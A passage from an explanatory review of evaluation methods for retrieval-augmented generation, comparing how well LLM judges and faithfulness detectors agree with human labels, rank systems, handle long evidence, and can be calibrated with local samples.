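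Judges can therefore be better at scoring whole systems than at judging single answers. In the TREC 2024 support study, GPT-4o's labels exactly matched people's on only 56% of the pairs that people judged from scratch, but its scores for whole systems had a correlation above 0.79 with theirs.

Conversely, a metric may measure faithfulness well even if it correlates weakly with human scores for overall quality. *Evaluating RAG Metrics in Applied Contexts* (Brabant, 2026) compared metrics from four libraries (Ragas, DeepEval, RAGChecker and Opik) with human scores on 96 questions about a telecoms company's business documents, all answered by one RAG system. Two employees scored each answer from 1 to 5 for overall quality, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.85. The faithfulness metrics correlated only weakly with these scores, but an answer can be faithful to the wrong passages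 and get a low score for quality.

RAGChecker's claim recall metric is meant to measure whether the search step found the right passages. Its correlation with the human scores for the answers was close to 0.7, stronger than Brabant thought retrieval alone could explain. He suspects that it partly measures how easy each question is. Easy questions tend to get better answers, so a metric that measured only question difficulty would correlate with human scores. But it would give every system the same score, so it would be useless for choosing between them.

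A study of one system can therefore rule out metrics that don't track human judgment, but it can't show that the rest would compare systems correctly. Brabant recommends including at least two systems, so that a metric has to distinguish between answers to the same question. Benchmarks of answer pairs already require this.

### Judges with similar scores

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five judges and detectors on the validation items of LLM-AggreFact, treating the four parts of RAGTruth as separate datasets. GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-7B had almost the same average balanced accuracy (76.9% and 76.7%), but they often flagged different claims. In five of the 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either flagged. A developer who reads the flagged answers to diagnose errors could reach different conclusions depending on the judge.

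GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck-7B also tended to make different kinds of mistakes. Their balanced accuracies on ExpertQA were almost equal, but GPT-4 Turbo caught 53% of the unsupported claims and passed 68% of the supported ones, while MiniCheck-7B caught 67% and passed 53%.

Such differences matter more when someone uses the verdicts to estimate error rates. One of the datasets, TofuEval-MediaSum, contains interview summaries written by six generators. The table shows the range across the six, counting a summary as unfaithful if any sentence in it is.

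| Source of the verdicts | Balanced accuracy | Unfaithful sentences | Unfaithful summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 19–20% | 38–49% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 68.5% | 6–13% | 19–27% |
| MiniCheck-7B | 72.1% | 15–19% | 30–40% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 68.8% | 30–36% | 59–79% |

GPT-4 Turbo and the smaller MiniCheck-RoBERTa have nearly the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo greatly understates the error rate and MiniCheck-RoBERTa greatly overstates it. The generator with the most unfaithful summaries by the human labels (49%) had the fewest according to GPT-4 Turbo (19%). With only about 100 summaries from each generator, the human labels don't firmly establish that this one was the worst, but they don't support GPT-4 Turbo's ranking of it as the best.

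Judging errors also shrink the measured gaps between generators on a second dataset, TofuEval-MeetingBank, as they did for Judge 1. The six generators' error rates range from 11.8% to 22.4% by the human labels, a spread of 10.6 points, but from 16.1% to 21.6% by MiniCheck-7B's verdicts, a spread of 5.5 points. The smaller spread is close to the 5.8 points expected if MiniCheck-7B's recall and false-alarm rate were the same for every generator. Five of the 15 pairs of generators differ significantly by the human labels, and MiniCheck-7B detected none of those differences.

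Godbole and Jia repeated this comparison on eight datasets. GPT-4 Turbo was wrong about whether the two generators differed significantly in 26% of pairs, and MiniCheck-7B in 20%. Neither judge ever reversed a significant difference, but they had few chances to, because most pairs did not differ significantly by the human labels.

Errors that depend on how a generator writes are more worrying. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their two-word sequences that also appear in the source. The judges often missed errors in claims that copied most of their wording, and in summaries and long answers they caught only about half of such unsupported claims. They were also more likely to reject a supported claim if it was heavily paraphrased. However much data was added, a generator that copies its sources would therefore look more faithful than it is, and one that rephrases them would look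 less faithful.

RAGTruth's recent news summaries show signs of the same problem. GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts overstated the lowest error rate among the smaller generators by 7.3 points, but overstated the lower of GPT-3.5 Turbo's and GPT-4's error rates by only 0.8 points. If the judge had treated both groups alike, the overstatement would probably have been larger for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, which are more reliable and so have more faithful sentences to flag by mistake.

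Godbole and Jia assume that the human labels are accurate. Seo and colleagues later found many wrong labels in LLM-AggreFact, most of them supported claims marked as unsupported. Some of GPT-4 Turbo's apparent leniency may therefore be correct, but label errors can't explain why one judge can report at least three times as many errors as another with a similar score.

### When the conclusion depends on the judge

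In *A Meta-Analysis of Evaluation Framework Reliability and Cross-Domain Generalization*, Neloy and Islam (2026) applied 20 evaluation frameworks to the same 200 items from RAGBench. The correlations between pairs of frameworks ranged from −0.28 to 0.90, with a median of 0.21. Neloy and Islam conclude that the frameworks do not all measure the same thing.

This is unsurprising because the 20 include BERTScore, a general measure of how similar two texts are. Scores from frameworks that use a language model as the judge correlated better with one another, averaging 0.55. Unfaithful answers are rare in RAGBench, which probably also lowers the correlations. If nearly every answer in a sample is faithful, good judges will give most of them similar scores, and small, irrelevant differences will cause much of the remaining variation.

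Neloy and Islam also combined verdicts from different groups of frameworks and found that 92.5% of the items were contested. This figure is a poor measure of how hard the items are, because the frameworks in one of the groups barely correlate even with each other (0.01 on average). But a developer who picked one of the 20 frameworks at random and called its output "faithfulness" could get very different results from a colleague who picked another.

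Mohammadi shows how changing the judge can remove a difference between two generators. He gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions with reference material that often covered only some of the parts. Each generator answered 30 such cases five times. A part counted as correct if the answer used only the material, or if it made no claim where the material had nothing relevant.

| Generator and prompt | Correct, Claude Haiku 4.5 as judge | Correct, Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge |
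|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, plain prompt | 54% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, plain prompt | 44% | 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, told to use only the material | 99% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to use only the material | 87% | 81% |

With the plain prompt, Haiku led Llama by 10 points when Haiku was the judge (95% interval 1 to 19). When Sonnet judged the same answers, Haiku trailed by 2 points (95% interval for Haiku's lead −11 to 8). Sonnet found many more unsupported additions than Haiku did in both generators' answers, especially Haiku's. Haiku may have been lenient towards its own answers, but Mohammadi points out that the two generators write differently, so the data can't distinguish self-preference from a general difference in strictness between the judges.

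The original 10-point lead was only just significant, so its disappearance isn't a dramatic change. The larger differences remained. Both judges put Haiku ahead when the prompt told the generators to use only the material, and both scored answers much higher with this instruction than without it.

Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found a similar mix of agreement and disagreement. They corrected the doubtful claims in 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged, using three methods: deleting the claims, replacing them with source text, and having a model rewrite them. Three judges then graded every version. The table shows the share of answers each judge flagged.

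| Judge | Original | Claims deleted | Claims replaced | Claims rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, but they differed on how well the methods worked. Deletion lowered the share of answers that Qwen flagged by 39 percentage points, but the share that Gemma flagged by only 4. On individual answers, the kappa for each pair of judges was between 0.07 and 0.48. The judges were also much stricter than RAGTruth's annotators. Of the 176 original answers that the annotators had passed, Qwen flagged 74%, Llama 78% and Gemma 98%.

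The shared ranking is more reliable than any of the percentages, but it doesn't show that deletion is the best method. A shorter answer gives a judge less to flag, and Mulakkayala and colleagues point out that a system can look arbitrarily good on a hallucination metric by deleting more of each answer. Deletion removed about a third of the text, and much of that text was probably sound, since 60% of the doubtful claims that the team could match to RAGTruth's labels had no error marked in them.

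### Longer and messier evidence

Most of the benchmarks described so far give the judge a few paragraphs or a single document. Research agents may run dozens of searches before writing a report, and a judge has to find a mistake somewhere in all that material. *Time to REFLECT* tests whether judges can do this. The researchers took records of agents' work and had a language model introduce one failure at one place in each, leaving the rest unchanged. Two annotators checked every pair of original and altered records, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.86. The fault is in the agent's reasoning in 140 pairs, in its use of tools in 132, and in the final report in 200.

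In the main test, the judge scored each version separately and had to give the original a strictly higher score. The last column covers only the reports with faithfulness errors.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports | Faithfulness in reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% | 43.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% | 33.7% |
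| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% | 34.9% |

These scores can fall below what tossing a coin would give because a tie counts as a failure. Qwen3 32B almost certainly gave both versions the same score in most of the 140 pairs, rather than preferring the faulty reasoning in all of them. The results therefore show that judges often miss a small fault in a long record, or notice it but don't change the overall score, not that they usually prefer the faulty version. A judge that scored on a finer scale might do better without reading any more carefully.

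When the judges graded individual steps or sections instead of the whole, GPT-5.4's accuracy on reports rose from 38.0% to 55.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. But some faults, such as a report drifting away from the question, were easier to see in the whole record. The judges did worse when they had to score the original above four to seven faulty versions at once, which is closer to how a developer would use a judge to choose the best of several drafts.

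Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *LRBench and Judge-R1*, built a much larger test, with over 100,000 labelled items from medicine, law and academic reviewing. The labels mark violations of six principles, including groundedness and factual consistency, in both the answer and the reasoning behind it. Zhao and colleagues report that leading judges had trouble finding subtle errors in long contexts. They trained a judge to search over several turns before giving a verdict, and it consistently beat single-turn judges on their benchmark.

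Some detectors also have trouble with long documents because they can read only a short stretch at a time. A program splits the document into chunks, and the claim passes if any one chunk supports it. If the evidence is spread over two chunks, neither may be enough. A benchmark of short passages would not reveal this weakness. Godbole and Jia ran MiniCheck-7B on chunks of 500 tokens, although it can read longer texts. On the Wikipedia claims in WiCE, the share of supported claims it wrongly rejected rose from 16% to 36%.

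Long evidence makes the reference labels less certain too. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues asked specialists with PhD-level knowledge to check claims like those in research agents' reports, including some whose correct verdict was already known. Working without help, the specialists got only 60.8% of the claims with known verdicts right. A judge that scored badly against labels from such experts might therefore be either less accurate or more accurate than the experts.

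### Systems tuned to their own judge

Developers often adjust a generator, keep the changes that make the judge flag fewer answers, and repeat. Some of those changes reduce the number of errors, while others only make errors harder for that judge to detect. Suppose a generator makes errors in 10% of its answers, and the judge catches 80% of them with no false alarms, so it flags 8% of answers. After tuning, it flags 4%. The error rate may have fallen to 5%, or it may still be 10% with the judge now catching only 40% of the errors. The judge's verdicts don't show which happened. A benchmark score doesn't either, because it measures the judge's accuracy on answers that weren't selected for passing that judge.

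The problem is most obvious when the same judge also filters answers. If the system withholds every answer the judge flags, and the judge then grades the rest again, it will find no errors. In this example, about 2% of the answers that reach users would still be unfaithful.

The study by Mulakkayala and colleagues may contain a mild case of this. Qwen 2.5 32B decided which claims needed correcting and was also one of the three judges, so the team added the other two. Qwen and Llama flagged similar shares of the original answers, but deleting claims lowered Qwen's share by 39 percentage points and Llama's by 26. Another difference between the two models could also explain this gap.

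*Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026) describes a TREC resource for comparing judges on fresh material. The judges grade the TREC entrants' answers before the human assessments exist, so no model can have learned those labels in training. The organisers hide the names of the competing systems and delay publishing the human results. They then compare each judge's labels with the assessors' labels, and its ranking of the systems with the official ranking.

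The pilot data come from three TREC 2025 tracks and include 163 sets of answers, or about 16,000 responses. Human assessment covers only some of the questions (22 of 105 in the RAG track). Farzi and colleagues ran a few simple judges to show how the comparison works. They report Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they agree on half of the pairs of systems:

| Track | No language model | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
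|---|---|---|---|
| RAG | 0.26 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| DRAGUN (credibility of news) | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.43 |

A τ of 0.51 means that Qwen put about 75% of system pairs in the official order. The method in the first column uses only word matching and length, yet it beat both language models on DRAGUN. These judges graded relevance and usefulness, so the results give little direct evidence about faithfulness. They do show that a judge's ability to rank systems can vary between tasks.

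Farzi and colleagues did test a faithfulness judge on the third track, RAGTIME. Llama 3.1 70B checked whether the cited documents supported each sentence, and its ranking of the systems had a τ of 0.47 with the official one. The official scores came from a closely related model, Llama 3.3 70B, yet the two rankings agreed on the order of only about 73% of the pairs. Part of the disagreement comes from how the two methods combined their verdicts. Because neither ranking came from people, the pilot results don't yet show how well a faithfulness judge's ranking matches people's.

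### A benchmark as a first screen

One reply to all these problems is that a benchmark only has to eliminate weak judges. The developer can then test the rest on a small sample of labelled answers from the system they will judge. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (2026) takes this approach. It describes a system for deciding whether RAG software is ready for release, which measures the judge's agreement with people again for every new domain.

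Benchmarks are quite good at this kind of screening. In Godbole and Jia's tests on LLM-AggreFact, an older detector called FactKB had an average balanced accuracy of 56.9%, barely better than guessing. A developer could reject it without local data. But a benchmark can also rule out a judge that would have suited the developer, if its labels follow a different rule from the developer's or its items are unusual, as FaithBench's are. Using two or three benchmarks with different origins would reduce that risk.

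The local sample may be too small to show whether a judge can be relied on. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) reports that, across 40 judgments, GPT-5's correctness scores had a correlation of 0.72 with people's. With so few items, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.84. A sample of this size can therefore rule out a useless judge, but it is too small to choose between two decent ones.

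A small sample is also much better at revealing false alarms than misses. The judge in the earlier example flags 1,375 of 10,000 answers, 425 of them correctly, and misses 75 errors. A developer who checks 100 of the flagged answers will learn that roughly a third of the flags are right. But 100 of the passed answers will contain about one error. The judge's recall will appear to be 100% if the developer finds no errors among them, 83% if they find one, and 71% if they find two. Looking for misses with planted errors takes less checking.

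Local labels can also be used to adjust the judge, but the results depend on the method. Godbole and Jia calibrated MiniCheck-7B on one RAGTruth generator's answers, then estimated the error rates of the other five generators. They tried a correction like Rogan and Gladen's and two ways of choosing the threshold. The table shows by how many percentage points, on average, the estimates differed from the human-labelled rates.

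| RAGTruth answers | No adjustment | Corrected by formula | Threshold set to match the error rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Questions | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Business overviews | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy made the estimates worse on all four sets. Balanced accuracy gives the rare unsupported claims as much weight as the common supported ones, so the threshold that maximizes it tends to allow many false alarms, which inflate the estimated error rate. The formula helped on only one set. It did worst when the calibration answers came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the most faithful generator, because those answers contained too few errors to estimate recall.

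The most successful method set the threshold so that the number of flags matched the number of human-labelled errors, which made misses and false alarms cancel out. It works only while the two remain about equal, so a large change in the generator's error rate could make the estimates wrong. Even with this method, the worst estimate for the business overviews was 13 points off on average. A developer comparing two generators would be safer labelling some answers from each.

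Local checking can also reveal faults in the judge's instructions. Mohammadi labelled three random samples of ten responses, each with three parts, without seeing the judge's verdicts. In the first round, he and the judge agreed on 28 of the 30 parts (a kappa of 0.89). Both disagreements were over correct answers that included an unsupported claim. His instructions hadn't covered such answers, so he created a separate verdict for them. Agreement then fell to 18 of 30 (0.45), partly because he made mistakes himself and partly because the new verdict was harder to apply. After he clarified the rules, agreement was 20 of 30 with Haiku as the judge (0.52) and 22 of 30 with Sonnet (0.61).

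If Mohammadi had stopped after the first round, its high agreement would have been misleading, because it came from instructions that overlooked an important kind of error. He recommends repeating the hand check whenever the judge or its instructions change. It also makes sense to repeat it when the generator changes.
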